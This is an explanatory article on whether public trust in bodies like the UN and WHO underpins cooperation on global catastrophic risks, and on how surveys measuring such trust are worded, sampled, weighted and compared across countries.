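# Public trust in international institutions and cooperation on global catastrophic risks

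## What is trust in an international institution, and why might cooperation need it?

Public trust in an international institution is ordinary people's expectation that a body such as the United Nations (UN) will do its work competently and properly without anyone watching over it. Political scientists study it to learn how citizens see a layer of government that they rarely deal with directly and never vote for. It also matters in practice because governments can handle some global dangers only by working together, and a common view holds that they will fail unless their publics trust the institutions in charge. *Future of International Cooperation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and Durch, 2026) calls trust "the essential foundation" of cooperation. Whether that is right depends partly on evidence and partly on what the terms mean, which is not always clear.

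### The threats, and why states struggle with them

A global catastrophic risk is a threat that could seriously harm human well-being worldwide. This definition follows Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 collection, *Global catastrophic risks*. Their rough threshold is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of the book. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* has contained a similar definition since December 2022, covering events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, abrupt climate change and threats from emerging technologies. The statute uses a separate term, existential risk, for human extinction, so a catastrophe can qualify without coming close to killing everyone.

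An international institution is a standing body that states create to make or carry out common rules. Examples include the UN, the World Health Organization (WHO), which coordinates the response to epidemics, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. These bodies depend on governments for their resources. *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues, 2022) points out that they have far smaller budgets and staffs than most states, and fewer sanctions to impose.

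Governments have a standing reason to contribute too little to global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* treats climate change, nuclear proliferation and pandemics as problems of supplying such goods. Suppose ten countries can each spend 4 units on cutting emissions, and each country's effort is worth 1 unit to every one of the ten. If all of them pay, each receives 10 and spends 4, for a gain of 6. If one drops out while the other nine pay, it receives 9 and spends nothing. Dropping out is the better choice whatever the others do, because a country's own effort costs it 4 and returns only 1 to it. If every government reasons this way, nobody pays and each gains 0 instead of 6. Economists call taking the benefit without paying "free-riding", and the general predicament is a collective-action problem.

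The cooperation problem varies with the threat. A review of *Why Cooperate?* gives polio eradication as a "weakest link" case because it succeeds only if every country does its part, which gives rich states a reason to help poor ones. With AI, the problem looks more like a race. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, describe firms and states putting speed ahead of caution, while jurisdictions loosen their safeguards to attract investment and talent. A country that keeps strict rules may therefore lose developers to countries with looser ones.

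No world government exists to enforce treaties, so they have to enforce themselves. *A Theory of International Co-operation* concludes that such a treaty can hold some 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperating are small. On this analysis, the binding constraint is deterring free-riders, and making members keep their word is secondary.

That calculation does not include public trust. A country whose citizens trust the WHO completely could still be better off letting others fund it. So if public trust matters to cooperation, it must do so by changing what governments stand to gain or lose, most plausibly at home.

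### Trust and its neighbours

Favourability toward an institution and trust in it often occur together, and surveys do not always separate them. Favourability is a general good or bad opinion. A person can like the UN without counting on it for anything, much as people like a charity they have never dealt with. Institutional trust involves relying on the body to act well when no one is watching.

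A legitimacy belief is the belief that an institution has the right to make decisions and exercises that right appropriately. A person can have this belief or trust without the other. Someone might trust a private foundation to deliver vaccines efficiently but think it has no right to tell a health ministry what to do. Someone else might accept that a court has the right to rule on a case but expect it to rule badly. Dellmuth and colleagues add that legitimacy in this sense is a fact about what people believe. Whether an institution deserves the belief is a question for political philosophy.

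"Confidence" is mostly a term used in surveys. Dellmuth and colleagues use answers about confidence to measure legitimacy beliefs, arguing that the word captures general faith in an institution beyond satisfaction with its latest results. Other researchers treat the same answers as a measure of trust. A reported fall in trust in the UN may therefore be based on answers that another study would treat as evidence of a fall in perceived legitimacy.

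The political scientist David Easton distinguished between specific and diffuse support, writing about national politics, notably in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is approval of what the authorities have recently done. Diffuse support is support for the institution itself, and it lasts longer. *Political Support*, a set of lecture slides on Easton's scheme, describes diffuse support as a "reservoir" made up of legitimacy and trust. A citizen who thinks the WHO handled the last epidemic badly but still wants it to handle the next one has withdrawn specific support and kept diffuse support.

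The reservoir of goodwill matters a good deal for a body that deals with catastrophes. Such a body will sometimes raise an alarm over an outbreak that turns out to be minor, or ask a country to accept losses to keep others safe. If its standing rose and fell with each decision, it would struggle to make unpopular ones.

The two kinds of support do affect each other, however. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* used a two-wave panel of West Germans between 1974 and 1976 to test whether people acquire their attitude to the political system early in life and keep it regardless of performance. It found instead that attitudes to the system responded to how satisfied people were. The study concerned a national government, but nothing suggests that goodwill toward international bodies would be more durable, and long disappointment could plausibly erode it too.

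### Five attitudes that come apart

Trust in an institution is one of at least five attitudes that affect whether the public supports a treaty on a global threat. Suppose a pollster asks Ines, a fictional nurse in Lisbon, about pandemics.

| Attitude | What it concerns | Ines's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat belief | Is the danger serious? | Yes. She expects another pandemic in her lifetime. |
| Cooperation in principle | Should countries deal with it together? | Yes. Viruses ignore borders. |
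| Institutional trust | Will this particular body act competently and properly? | No. She thinks the WHO bends to powerful members. |
| Accepting costs | Would she give something up? | Yes, three euros a month in extra tax. |
| Agreement support | Does she approve of this treaty, on these terms? | No, if the WHO could order border closures. Yes, if national agencies pooled their vaccine stocks. |

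Each of Ines's answers is reasonable, and none of them determines the next. A pollster who asked only the first two questions would expect her to support any pandemic treaty, including the border-closure version, which she opposes. If the pollster asked only about the WHO, they would record her as an opponent and miss her support for the vaccine pool. Her neighbour might trust the WHO strongly and still refuse to pay anything.

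Real respondents hold combinations of attitudes that look just as odd at first. In the American survey by Sargent and colleagues, people who cared more about United States leadership in AI were also more likely to name a multinational partnership as the body they would trust to run advanced systems.

### From opinion to treaty

Attitudes like these affect what states do indirectly, through several steps. In outline, they shape what politicians expect to win or lose at elections, and those expectations shape what leaders will negotiate and what their countries will ratify. Once an agreement is in force, it needs money, and then governments and citizens have to do what it requires. Any of these steps can fail, and trust could matter in a different way at each one.

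Trust in an international institution affects elections only if voters notice the issue. Someone who distrusts the WHO but votes on housing costs puts no pressure on politicians over the WHO. Dellmuth and colleagues argue that global bodies have become openly disputed in politics in recent decades, and recall that scholars once assumed the general public was mostly passive about them. A politician can now hope to win votes by attacking such a body, though the attack should win fewer votes where trust in it is high.

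*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the standard account of negotiation and ratification. It describes a national leader as playing at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at the international table (Level I). Legislators, parties, agencies, interest groups and sometimes the wider public sit at the domestic table (Level II). Any deal made at Level I must be approved at Level II. Putnam calls this approval "ratification", whether it is a formal vote or informal consent that the deal needs in order to work. The domestic side can only accept or reject the deal, because changing the text reopens the international talks.

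His central concept is the win-set, meaning all the agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home. A deal is possible only where the parties' win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Their size depends on the ratification rule and on how bad people think having no agreement would be. It also depends on how many people are "isolationists", who resist cooperation in general, and how many are "internationalists", who support it on almost any terms.

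Trust in an institution could alter the win-set directly. A treaty needs 67 votes in the United States Senate if all 100 members vote. Suppose 75 senators prefer a biosecurity treaty to no treaty, but then learn that a UN body will carry out the inspections. If ten of them withdraw their support because their constituents distrust that body, only 65 votes remain and the treaty fails, even though its substance has not changed.

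Public distrust can sometimes help a government negotiate. Putnam, following the economist Thomas Schelling, notes that a small win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, strengthens a negotiator's hand. During the Panama Canal talks, American negotiators warned several times that any treaty had to satisfy at least sixty-seven senators. A sceptical public might similarly help its government win tighter audits or lower contributions. But if both sides face sceptical publics, their win-sets may no longer overlap, making a treaty impossible.

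A treaty can also be ratified when the public is divided. Putnam gives a numerical example that can be applied to trust. Suppose one draft treaty relies on a UN agency and another relies on national agencies checking each other. Forty-five percent of constituents will accept only the first, 45 percent will accept only the second, and the remaining 10 percent prefer either draft to no agreement. Each draft then beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can agree to whichever one the other side will sign. If 90 percent would accept only the first, the second could not be ratified.

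Ratification may also depend on trust in someone other than the institution. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) finds that dovish presidents seeking approval for arms reductions face a credibility gap, which they can close by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. In such a case, voters may support a treaty because they trust the people endorsing it, even if they know little about its inspectors.

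Ratification can also fail after a leader has promised in good faith, which Putnam calls involuntary defection to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule, but Congress never approved the change. Partners who foresee such failures become less willing to sign, so visible public distrust in one country could weaken an agreement before any vote.

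When voters dislike an institution that depends on contributions, governments can easily cut its funding. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that too little legitimacy could restrict the WHO's funding, discourage participation and push governments toward rival bodies. They cite the first Trump administration's denunciations of the WHO during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of such difficulties.

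Compliance with an international agreement involves more people than the governments that signed it. In one of Putnam's examples, a debtor country accepts an austerity programme from the International Monetary Fund, but its labour unions withhold the cooperation the programme needs. Sargent and colleagues expect a similar problem with AI, where technically sound oversight may still meet resistance if the public distrusts the overseer. Each side needs less trust where inspectors can count warheads or satellites can measure emissions, but people must still believe the inspectors.

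Cooperation can also come before trust, because an institution may earn trust by performing well. Dellmuth and colleagues mention the stranger possibilities that a highly regarded institution might grow complacent and perform worse, or that a legitimacy crisis might push an institution to reform.

### What "condition" could mean

Calling public trust a condition for cooperation could mean that it is necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful. Putnam's account of the 1978 Bonn economic summit shows why the distinction matters. West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Japan agreed to pursue 7 percent growth, and the United States agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy but was outnumbered. Putnam concludes that international pressure was necessary for these changes but would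 not have been sufficient without domestic support.

If public trust is necessary for cooperation, cooperation never happens without it. Ponzio and colleagues come close to this claim when they call trust an "essential foundation", though they mean trust between states as well as between citizens and institutions. One well-documented exception would refute the strict claim. It would have to be an agreement that required its members to give something up, and that they ratified, funded and obeyed for years while the publics whose support mattered distrusted the institution or had no view of it. A defender might reply that some small amount of trust must have been present, so the claim is testable only if one says in advance how much trust is enough and whose trust counts.

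If trust is sufficient for cooperation, then governments cooperate wherever the public trusts the institution. A plan to restore cooperation by rebuilding trust, without changing any government's incentives, relies on something close to this, even though the claim sounds too strong for anyone to hold when stated outright. Evidence against it would be a case in which trust was high and governments had a real chance to agree, but still failed to reach or honour a deal.

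On the helpful reading, trust raises the chances of cooperation, other things being equal. A single case can't refute this, just as one long-lived smoker doesn't refute the link between smoking and cancer. Refuting it would take comparisons showing that governments facing similar threats and costs cooperate about equally often whether or not their publics trust the institution, and experiments in which raising or lowering trust leaves support for an agreement unchanged. These studies would need to be large enough to detect a modest effect. A correlation alone would not confirm the reading either, because successful cooperation may itself produce trust, and some people may favour both the institution and the treaty simply because they favour working with other countries. Trust could also help at one step towards cooperation but not at another, for instance by protecting a budget without changing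 any vote on ratification.

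## How do surveys measure these attitudes?

Researchers need data on public opinion to test whether trust helps cooperation, and almost all of that data comes from surveys. A survey percentage depends on the wording of the question, the answer options and who responds. It also depends on how the pollster treats people who have no opinion and how an analyst combines results from different countries. Any one of these can shift a result by more than opinion typically changes in a year.

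### Wording and scales

In the *Topline questionnaire* (2026) from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewers ask whether people have a very favourable, somewhat favourable, somewhat unfavourable or very unfavourable opinion of the UN. The answers measure general opinion of the UN rather than trust in it.

Interviewers for the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, name a series of organisations and ask how much "confidence" people have in each, with four possible answers. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study of AI regulation, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also uses the word "confidence" but offers seven answers. The polling company Focaldata uses the word "trust" in its survey for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025).

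| Survey | Asks about | Answers on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Opinion of the UN | Very or somewhat favourable, somewhat or very unfavourable |
| World Values Survey | Confidence in the UN | A great deal, quite a lot, not very much, none at all |
| Focaldata for the Rockefeller Foundation | Trust in the UN | A great deal, some, not much, none at all, don't know |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Confidence in the UN | Seven points from "very little" to "very much", with "some" in the middle |

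The word "some" is a bigger problem for comparing surveys than the difference between "trust" and "confidence". A man with some faith in the UN, but not a lot, could be classified in three ways without changing his opinion. Focaldata would record "some trust" and count him among those who trust the UN. The World Values Survey has no such answer, so he would have to choose between "quite a lot" and "not very much", and could easily end up on the negative side. On Lundgren and Tallberg's scale he would score 4, and their comparison of people with high and low trust excludes everyone with that score.

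Answer labels can also change after the interview. Our World in Data's *Confidence in the United Nations* (2025), which presents World Values Survey results, describes the positive answers as "trust completely" and "trust somewhat", although the question it quotes offers neither. It also dates each figure by the last year of the survey wave, so a figure marked 2022 may come from interviews in 2017, too early to show any effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on trust.

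Dellmuth and her co-authors infer legitimacy from answers about confidence rather than asking about it directly. They placed questions in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey about the UN, the WHO, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the International Criminal Court. With answers on all six, an analyst can at least see whether a person rates them differently or gives them all the same rating.

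Measuring the other attitudes requires separate questions. For *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026), an annual report by the campaigning research group Global Nation, the polling company Ipsos asked whether people agreed that their taxes should go towards solving global problems. This question is about accepting costs, though it didn't specify an amount. Ipsos also asked whether people agreed that international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to certain problems, such as pollution. This comes closer to measuring legitimacy than any of the confidence questions do, but it is about international bodies in general rather than the record of any one of them.

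Lundgren and Tallberg measure internationalism by asking whether a country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces its sovereignty. The condition makes agreement more meaningful, because people can't support cooperation in the abstract while ignoring the loss of sovereignty. It also makes disagreement harder to interpret, since a person who says no may dislike cooperation, or may like it but not enough to give up sovereignty.

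### Who answers

A probability sample gives every adult in a country a known chance of selection, for example by drawing addresses at random. Ipsos interviewed a probability sample of 3,056 adults for the British part of the World Values Survey in 2022, according to King's College London. It recruited extra people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland so that researchers could compare the four nations. These three nations supplied nearly half the sample, far more than their share of the population, so researchers have to give each of their answers less weight when calculating a British average.

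Online panels are cheaper. A company invites people who have signed up to take surveys and stops when it has filled its quotas for traits such as age, gender and education. Focaldata reached 36,405 adults in 34 countries through such panels, and the survey firm Dynata recruited 14,239 in seven countries for Lundgren and Tallberg. Quotas make a sample resemble the population only on the traits the company counts. If people who join panels trust institutions more than other people of the same age and education do, the figures will be too high, and a larger panel won't correct them.

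Online panels are least representative where many people are poor or offline. Ipsos considers its online samples representative of adults under 75 in 16 of the 31 countries that Global Nation covers. In the other 15, including India, China, Brazil and South Africa, the samples over-represent urban and better "connected" people.

Results depend on how people are surveyed as well as on who they are. In Pew's early 2020 surveys of Americans, 64 percent of telephone respondents viewed the UN favourably, 29 percent viewed it unfavourably, and 7 percent gave no answer. Online, the figures were 60, 38 and 2 percent. Speaking to an interviewer may make people more polite about the UN, or more willing to admit they have no view. Either way, joining the older telephone series to the newer online one would show a rise in unfavourable views that is partly due to the change in method.

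### Sampling error

Even a perfect random sample will differ from the population by chance. The usual margin of error, at 95 percent confidence, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. If 55 percent of 1,000 people say they trust the UN, the square root is 0.0157 and the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. The true figure probably lies between 52 and 58 percent.

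A change in trust between two surveys is less certain than the level measured in either one, because both surveys contain error. The errors of two independent samples combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if each survey has a margin of error of 3.1 points, the margin for the difference is 3.1 × √2, or about 4.4 points. A fall from 55 to 52 percent is smaller than that and could easily be chance.

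Pew's *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) lists ten countries where the share of people with a favourable view of the UN fell by a statistically significant amount. The United States is on the list with a fall of 3 points, which implies American samples well above 1,000. Spain is not, although Pew's questionnaire document shows a fall there from 53 to 47 percent. With simple random samples of 1,000, any change above 4.4 points would be significant, so the true margin for Spain must be wider.

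The main reason for wider margins is the design effect, the loss of precision from clustering interviews in a few places or from counting some people more than others. Lundgren and Tallberg publish enough information to estimate the loss from weighting. In India they reached few people with little schooling, so they gave some of those respondents up to 17 times the average weight. A common approximation scales the weights to average one, then divides the sample size by one plus the square of their standard deviation. For India that standard deviation is 2.39, so 2,060 interviews give about as much precision as 307 equally weighted ones. For Germany it is 0.16, and 2,010 interviews give about as much as 1,960. A result of 55 percent would then have a margin of error of 5.6 points in India and 2.2 in Germany. The approximation is rough, but the errors in their own experiment are also more than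 twice as large for India as for Germany.

Focaldata states a margin of error of 2 to 4 percentage points for each country. The standard formula gives similar margins for its samples of 708 to 1,266 people, but it assumes random sampling, and Focaldata used quota panels. The margin reflects how much the results would vary if the company repeated the survey with the same kind of panel. It doesn't include any difference between panel members and the rest of the population, which could well be larger.

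### People with no opinion

In India in 2026, Pew found that 40 percent of respondents viewed the UN favourably, 18 percent viewed it unfavourably and 41 percent gave no opinion. The 40 percent figure can mislead on its own because so many people gave no opinion. Among those who did, 69 percent (40 out of 58) were favourable, compared with 56 percent in the United States, where almost everyone answers.

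Both figures are correct. The 40 percent is the share of Indian adults who expressed a favourable view of the UN, which is the number a politician might want. The 69 percent describes Indian opinion as a whole only if the 41 percent who gave no opinion would divide the same way as the rest, and there is little reason to expect that, since they may know or care less about the UN. The answers alone show only that between 40 and 81 percent of Indian adults would be favourable if everyone had to choose.

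Non-response can also create a false trend or hide a real one. Pew keeps its Indian figures for 2023 in a separate table because far more people answered that year. In 2023, 60 percent were favourable, 28 percent were unfavourable and 12 percent had no opinion. Among people with a view, the favourable share was almost the same in 2023 (68 percent) and 2026 (69 percent), even though the favourable share of all respondents was 20 points lower in 2026.

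The headline measure, the share of all respondents with a favourable opinion, can understate a change in attitudes. In Bangladesh, favourable opinion of the UN fell from 58 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2026, too little to put the country on Fagan and Armeli's list of significant falls. But unfavourable opinion rose from 15 to 35 percent, while the share giving no answer fell from 27 to 12 percent. Among respondents who gave an opinion, the favourable share fell from 79 to 60 percent, which may be the largest shift in the survey.

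Interviewers also affect these numbers. In the World Values Survey, they are not supposed to read out "don't know" and should record it only if the respondent volunteers it. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the data from Jordan, 28 percent of respondents had no answer about the UN, compared with 0.3 percent in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), the entry for Malaysia. Malaysians may know more about the UN, but a gap that wide suggests that interviewers in the two countries also differed in how hard they pressed for a reply. Some people who are pressed will form an opinion on the spot.

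Comparisons between groups within a country can mislead in the same way. In India, 46 percent of adults under 35 viewed the UN favourably, against 30 percent of those aged 50 and over. Fagan and Armeli caution that older people in several countries are less likely to answer, so part of such a gap may reflect missing answers rather than unfavourable views.

### From many countries to one figure

Reports often reduce dozens of countries to a single "global" number, and there is no neutral way to do it. Fagan and Armeli use the median, the figure for the middle country when all 37 are ranked, so Sri Lanka counts as much as India. They calculate the medians for favourable and unfavourable views separately, so the two figures may come from different countries and need not add up to any fixed total.

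Focaldata interviewed roughly a thousand people in each country and pooled all respondents to calculate its global figures, so Uruguay affects those figures about as much as China does.

Global Nation weights countries by income group, with each high-income country contributing 1.1 percent of the global score and each middle-income country 6 percent. The group gives middle-income countries more weight because its survey includes many rich countries, which on average have much smaller populations. It avoided weighting strictly by population because India and China would have dominated the result.

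How a survey combines country results can change its overall finding. Suppose 40 percent of people agree with a statement in each of 18 high-income countries, and 60 percent agree in each of 13 middle-income countries. The plain average of the 31 countries is 48 percent. With Global Nation's weights, scaled to add up to 100, the average is 56 percent. The median is 40 percent because more than half of the countries are high-income. A headline writer could use the same interviews to report that most of the world agrees, that the world is evenly split, or that most of the world does not agree.

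Weights like these are defensible if the aim is to describe people rather than countries, but here they give the most influence to the least representative samples. In almost all the middle-income countries in Global Nation's survey, Ipsos reached a public that was more urban and connected than the population as a whole. The survey leaves out low-income countries because of cost. The weighting distorts its figures for change over time less, since the same weights apply each year, but a rise concentrated in middle-income countries will still look larger than it would in an unweighted average.

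### Does the same answer mean the same thing everywhere?

Suppose 60 percent of people in one country and 45 percent in another say they have confidence in the UN. The gap could reflect a real difference in trust, but it could also arise because the answer "quite a lot" translates into a stronger phrase in one language, or because people in one country avoid the ends of a scale. Allum, Read and Sturgis (2018) write in *Evaluating change in social and political trust in Europe* that researchers have theories about things they can't observe, such as attitudes, and measure those things with answers full of error, so they must explain how the answers relate to what they are measuring.

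The simplest model treats a person's answer as the sum of a few parts:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The intercept is the answer that people with zero trust would give on average. The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the question or being in a bad mood. A set of questions has measurement invariance when the intercepts and loadings are the same in every country, so that people with equal trust give equal answers apart from error.

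Suppose trust in the UN runs from 0 to 10 and survey answers run from 1 to 7. In country A, the intercept is 1, the loading is 0.5 and average trust is 6, so the average answer is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. In country B, people tend to choose higher answers on any scale, so the intercept is 2. The loading is again 0.5 and average trust is only 5, so the average answer is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. Country B therefore has the higher average answer even though it trusts the UN less.

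Researchers test for invariance in stages. They first check that the same questions group together in each country (configural invariance). They then check that the loadings are also equal across countries (metric invariance), which lets them compare relationships, such as whether trust is as strongly associated with support for a treaty in Kenya as in Japan. To compare average levels of trust, they also need equal intercepts (scalar invariance). Countries A and B pass the metric test but fail the scalar one.

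Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal for regulating AI higher than people elsewhere did, including proposals that contradicted each other. This looks like an intercept problem, in which one group gives higher ratings regardless of what is being rated. The researchers attributed it to response habits and relied mainly on questions that made people choose between two proposals, so that respondents could not favor both.

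The evidence on whether trust questions pass these tests is mixed, and most of it concerns national institutions such as parliaments, courts and the police. In *Institutional Trust in Cross-National Research*, Mendes Fialho applied a model with three separate kinds of institutional trust to 40 countries in the World Values Survey of 2005–2009. The model fitted well, and the tests supported comparisons within and between cultural regions, but he urged care in choosing which countries to compare. Other researchers have found that political trust is only partly comparable, or comparable only among some of the countries they examined.

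The problem is worse for the UN because most surveys ask only one question about it, and testing invariance requires several questions about the same attitude. With one question, Country B's average answer of 4.5 fits an intercept of 2 and average trust of 5 as well as it fits an intercept of 1 and average trust of 7. The World Values Survey's questions about six bodies make a test possible if trust in the six is similar enough to count as one attitude.

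Until such tests exist, changes within a country deserve more weight than gaps between countries. If Japanese respondents are equally sparing with praise every year, their restraint won't affect the change in Japan's scores from 2025 to 2026, but it will distort a comparison with Kenya.

### Agreement, order and sponsors

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. In a hypothetical poll, half the sample hears "Our country should compromise to solve global problems", and 55 percent agree. The other half hears "Our country should put its own interests first, even if global problems go unsolved", and 60 percent agree. If the halves are alike, at least 15 percent of people would have agreed with both statements. A poll that used only one of the statements would have missed this overlap and reported majority support for that statement.

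When Focaldata asked people whether they agreed that their country should cooperate on global challenges even at some cost to national interests, 55 percent agreed. When it made them choose, 44 percent preferred compromise and 46 percent preferred that their country pursue its own interests even when others disagree. Agreement bias, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, probably explains part of the drop from 55 to 44 percent. But the agree–disagree scale also had a middle option, and the forced choice mentioned disagreement with other countries, which may have brought a sharper conflict to mind. Agreeing is the internationalist answer to all three of Global Nation's statements, so the levels of support it reports are probably somewhat too high. The year-to-year changes should still be reliable if the habit of agreeing is stable.

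Earlier questions in a survey also affect answers. *Trust in context* (Brosius, van Elsas and de Vreese, 2020) tested this for trust in the European Union (EU) with online experiments in the Netherlands, Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain, each with between 1,942 and 2,895 people. Participants rated their trust in the EU and in their national government on a seven-point scale. The experiments randomized which question came first and whether the two appeared together or in separate blocks with other questions in between.

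Asking about the national government first generally lowered reported trust in the EU, especially among people dissatisfied with that government. Placing the two questions together made the answers more similar, whichever came first.

These results bear on trust extrapolation, the idea that people judge a remote international institution by how much they trust familiar national ones. The drop in EU trust after a reminder of national politics is good evidence that extrapolation happens, because the question order was random. But the clustering effect means that surveys exaggerate it. Most evidence for extrapolation is a high correlation between national and international trust, usually from surveys that list both kinds of institution together, with the national ones first. Lundgren and Tallberg's questionnaire also places confidence in the national government directly before confidence in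 the UN. Brosius and colleagues studied only the EU, which Europeans hear about far more often than the WHO. The previous question might influence answers more when people know even less about an institution.

People may also adjust their answers to suit whoever they think is behind the survey. Isani and Schlipphak's *Who is asking?* (2022) uses Afrobarometer data from 53,935 people in 36 African countries, collected between 2014 and 2016. The survey asked respondents who they thought had commissioned it. Those who thought the government had done so reported more trust in the president, parliament and local government, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for other explanations of trust.

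The proposed explanation is fear, but the data don't settle whether it is correct. People who suspect that the government is running the survey may differ from other respondents in other ways, since these beliefs weren't randomly assigned. Similar comparisons in some African countries have found no systematic bias. If fear does inflate reported trust in the government, it could also distort reported trust in the UN. It could raise reported trust where respondents extrapolate from the government to the UN, and lower it where the regime treats the UN as an enemy.

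A survey's sponsor can also change who takes part. Isani and Schlipphak describe research in Lebanon in which people who thought an American or Canadian embassy was behind a survey refused more often, and those who still took part were more pro-American. A poll on trust in the UN that carries the UN's name could lose the organization's critics in the same way.

### List experiments

A list experiment can measure a view that people have reason to hide, because respondents don't have to say whether they hold it. Suppose a government has denounced the WHO, and a pollster suspects that citizens who trust the WHO won't admit it. She randomly splits 1,000 people into two equal groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have visited the capital", and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with those four statements plus "I trust the WHO". If the averages are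 1.8 and 2.3, the difference of 0.5 must come from the added statement, so about 50 percent trust the WHO. If only 35 percent of a separate sample say they trust it when she asks directly, then roughly 15 percent of citizens trust the WHO but hide it out of fear or embarrassment.

Hiding individual answers makes the estimate less precise, because the counts also vary from person to person for reasons unrelated to the WHO. If their standard deviation is 1, the margin of error on that 50 percent is about 12 points, four times the margin on a direct question to 1,000 people. The pollster's 15-point gap would then be only just distinguishable from chance.

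Researchers have used list experiments mostly to measure support for national leaders. Isani and Schlipphak report two sets of results on Vladimir Putin. Kalinin's experiments suggested that direct questions overstated his electoral support by roughly 20 percent, while Frye and colleagues put his approval about ten percentage points below the figure from direct questions. Both studies found that some respondents concealed their views, but the results also imply that most of the stated support was real.

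The calculation is valid only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they judge the others. The method also fails for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because a total of five reveals that person's answer. A list experiment can help only with people hiding their views, not with people who have never thought about the WHO. Because it produces an average for a group rather than an answer for each person, it is also poorly suited to finding out whether those who trust an institution support its treaties.

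### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment can show which terms of an agreement matter to people. Lundgren and Tallberg gave each person nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This randomization made proposals for international rules no more likely than others to stress safety, so any consistent difference in how often people chose them must come from the rules being international.

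The main result of such an experiment is the marginal mean, the share of times people choose a proposal with a given feature. One experiment might present 1,000 pairs of pandemic treaties that differ in who carries out inspections.

- In 600 pairs, one treaty uses the WHO and the other uses national agencies. People choose the WHO version 360 times.
- In 200 pairs both treaties use the WHO, and in 200 both use national agencies. One of the two wins each time, whatever people think of the inspectors.

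Treaties with WHO inspectors appear 1,000 times and win 560 times, 360 of them against treaties with national inspectors and 200 in pairs where both treaties have WHO inspectors. Their marginal mean is therefore 56 percent. Treaties with national inspectors win 240 + 200 = 440 times, or 44 percent. The 12-point difference is the average effect of switching from national agencies to the WHO. When the two treaties had different inspectors, people chose the WHO 60 percent of the time. Matching pairs bring both marginal means closer to 50 percent, so marginal means understate how lopsided a preference is. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, the two proposals matched on any given feature about 43 percent of the time.

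The design avoids some of the faults of ordinary questions because respondents aren't asked to agree with a statement or rate anything on a scale. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose the first proposal 55.8 percent of the time, but this didn't favour any feature because each appeared equally often in each position. Only 61 percent of respondents passed an attention check that told them to tick "Radio" and "TikTok" and ignore the rest of the question. Excluding those who failed made the preferences slightly stronger, as one would expect if inattentive respondents were choosing more or less at random.

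A marginal mean of 56 percent for WHO inspections means that people chose treaties with inspections 56 percent of the time, not that 56 percent of people support inspections. Respondents have to choose one of two treaties even if they oppose both, so the average across all proposals is always 50 percent. In Putnam's account, ratification depends on whether people prefer a deal to no deal, which a forced choice between two deals doesn't measure. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also asked people to rate each proposal from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", although this brings back the differences in how people use scales. Averages also can't distinguish a mild preference shared by most people from a strong one held by a minority, and that minority may matter more at an election.

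Conjoint experiments also can't show whether trust in the WHO itself leads people to choose WHO inspections. They randomize the terms of the treaty but not people's trust, so those who trust the WHO may choose its inspections because they favor cooperation in general. Ruling that out would require an experiment that randomly varies trust, for example by giving some people a record of the WHO's successes and others a record of its failures before they see a treaty.

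## Do people think global threats call for international cooperation?

Most people in most countries tell pollsters that global threats are serious and that governments should work together on them. The size of the majority depends on what the question asks people to give up. Support seems to have fallen in 2025 and risen in 2026, though surveys differ on how far and where.

### Which threats people worry about

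The Global Challenges Foundation, a think tank in Stockholm, has commissioned several surveys about global catastrophic risks. For the *Global Risks Survey* (2017), the British polling company ComRes interviewed 8,101 adults aged 18 to 64 online in April and May 2017, with about 1,000 people each in Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

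ComRes described global catastrophic risks as hypothetical events that could affect at least 10 percent of the world's population. It then listed seven events and asked whether each could count as such a risk. Large majorities agreed about six of them, from 77 percent for pandemics to 86 percent for pollution and for political violence escalating into war. ComRes made agreement easy by telling people that the events on the list "have been identified as global catastrophic risks". The word "affect" also made the definition broad, since a rise in food prices could affect a tenth of humanity.

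ComRes also asked people to rank the seven threats by how urgently each needed a response. Weapons of mass destruction came first, with 62 percent putting them in the top three, followed by political violence and war (57 percent) and climate change (56 percent). Pollution (40 percent), pandemics (37 percent) and population growth (32 percent) fell below the 43 percent expected if everyone had answered at random. Priorities varied a lot between countries. In China, 60 percent put pollution in the top three, compared with 28 percent in the United Kingdom.

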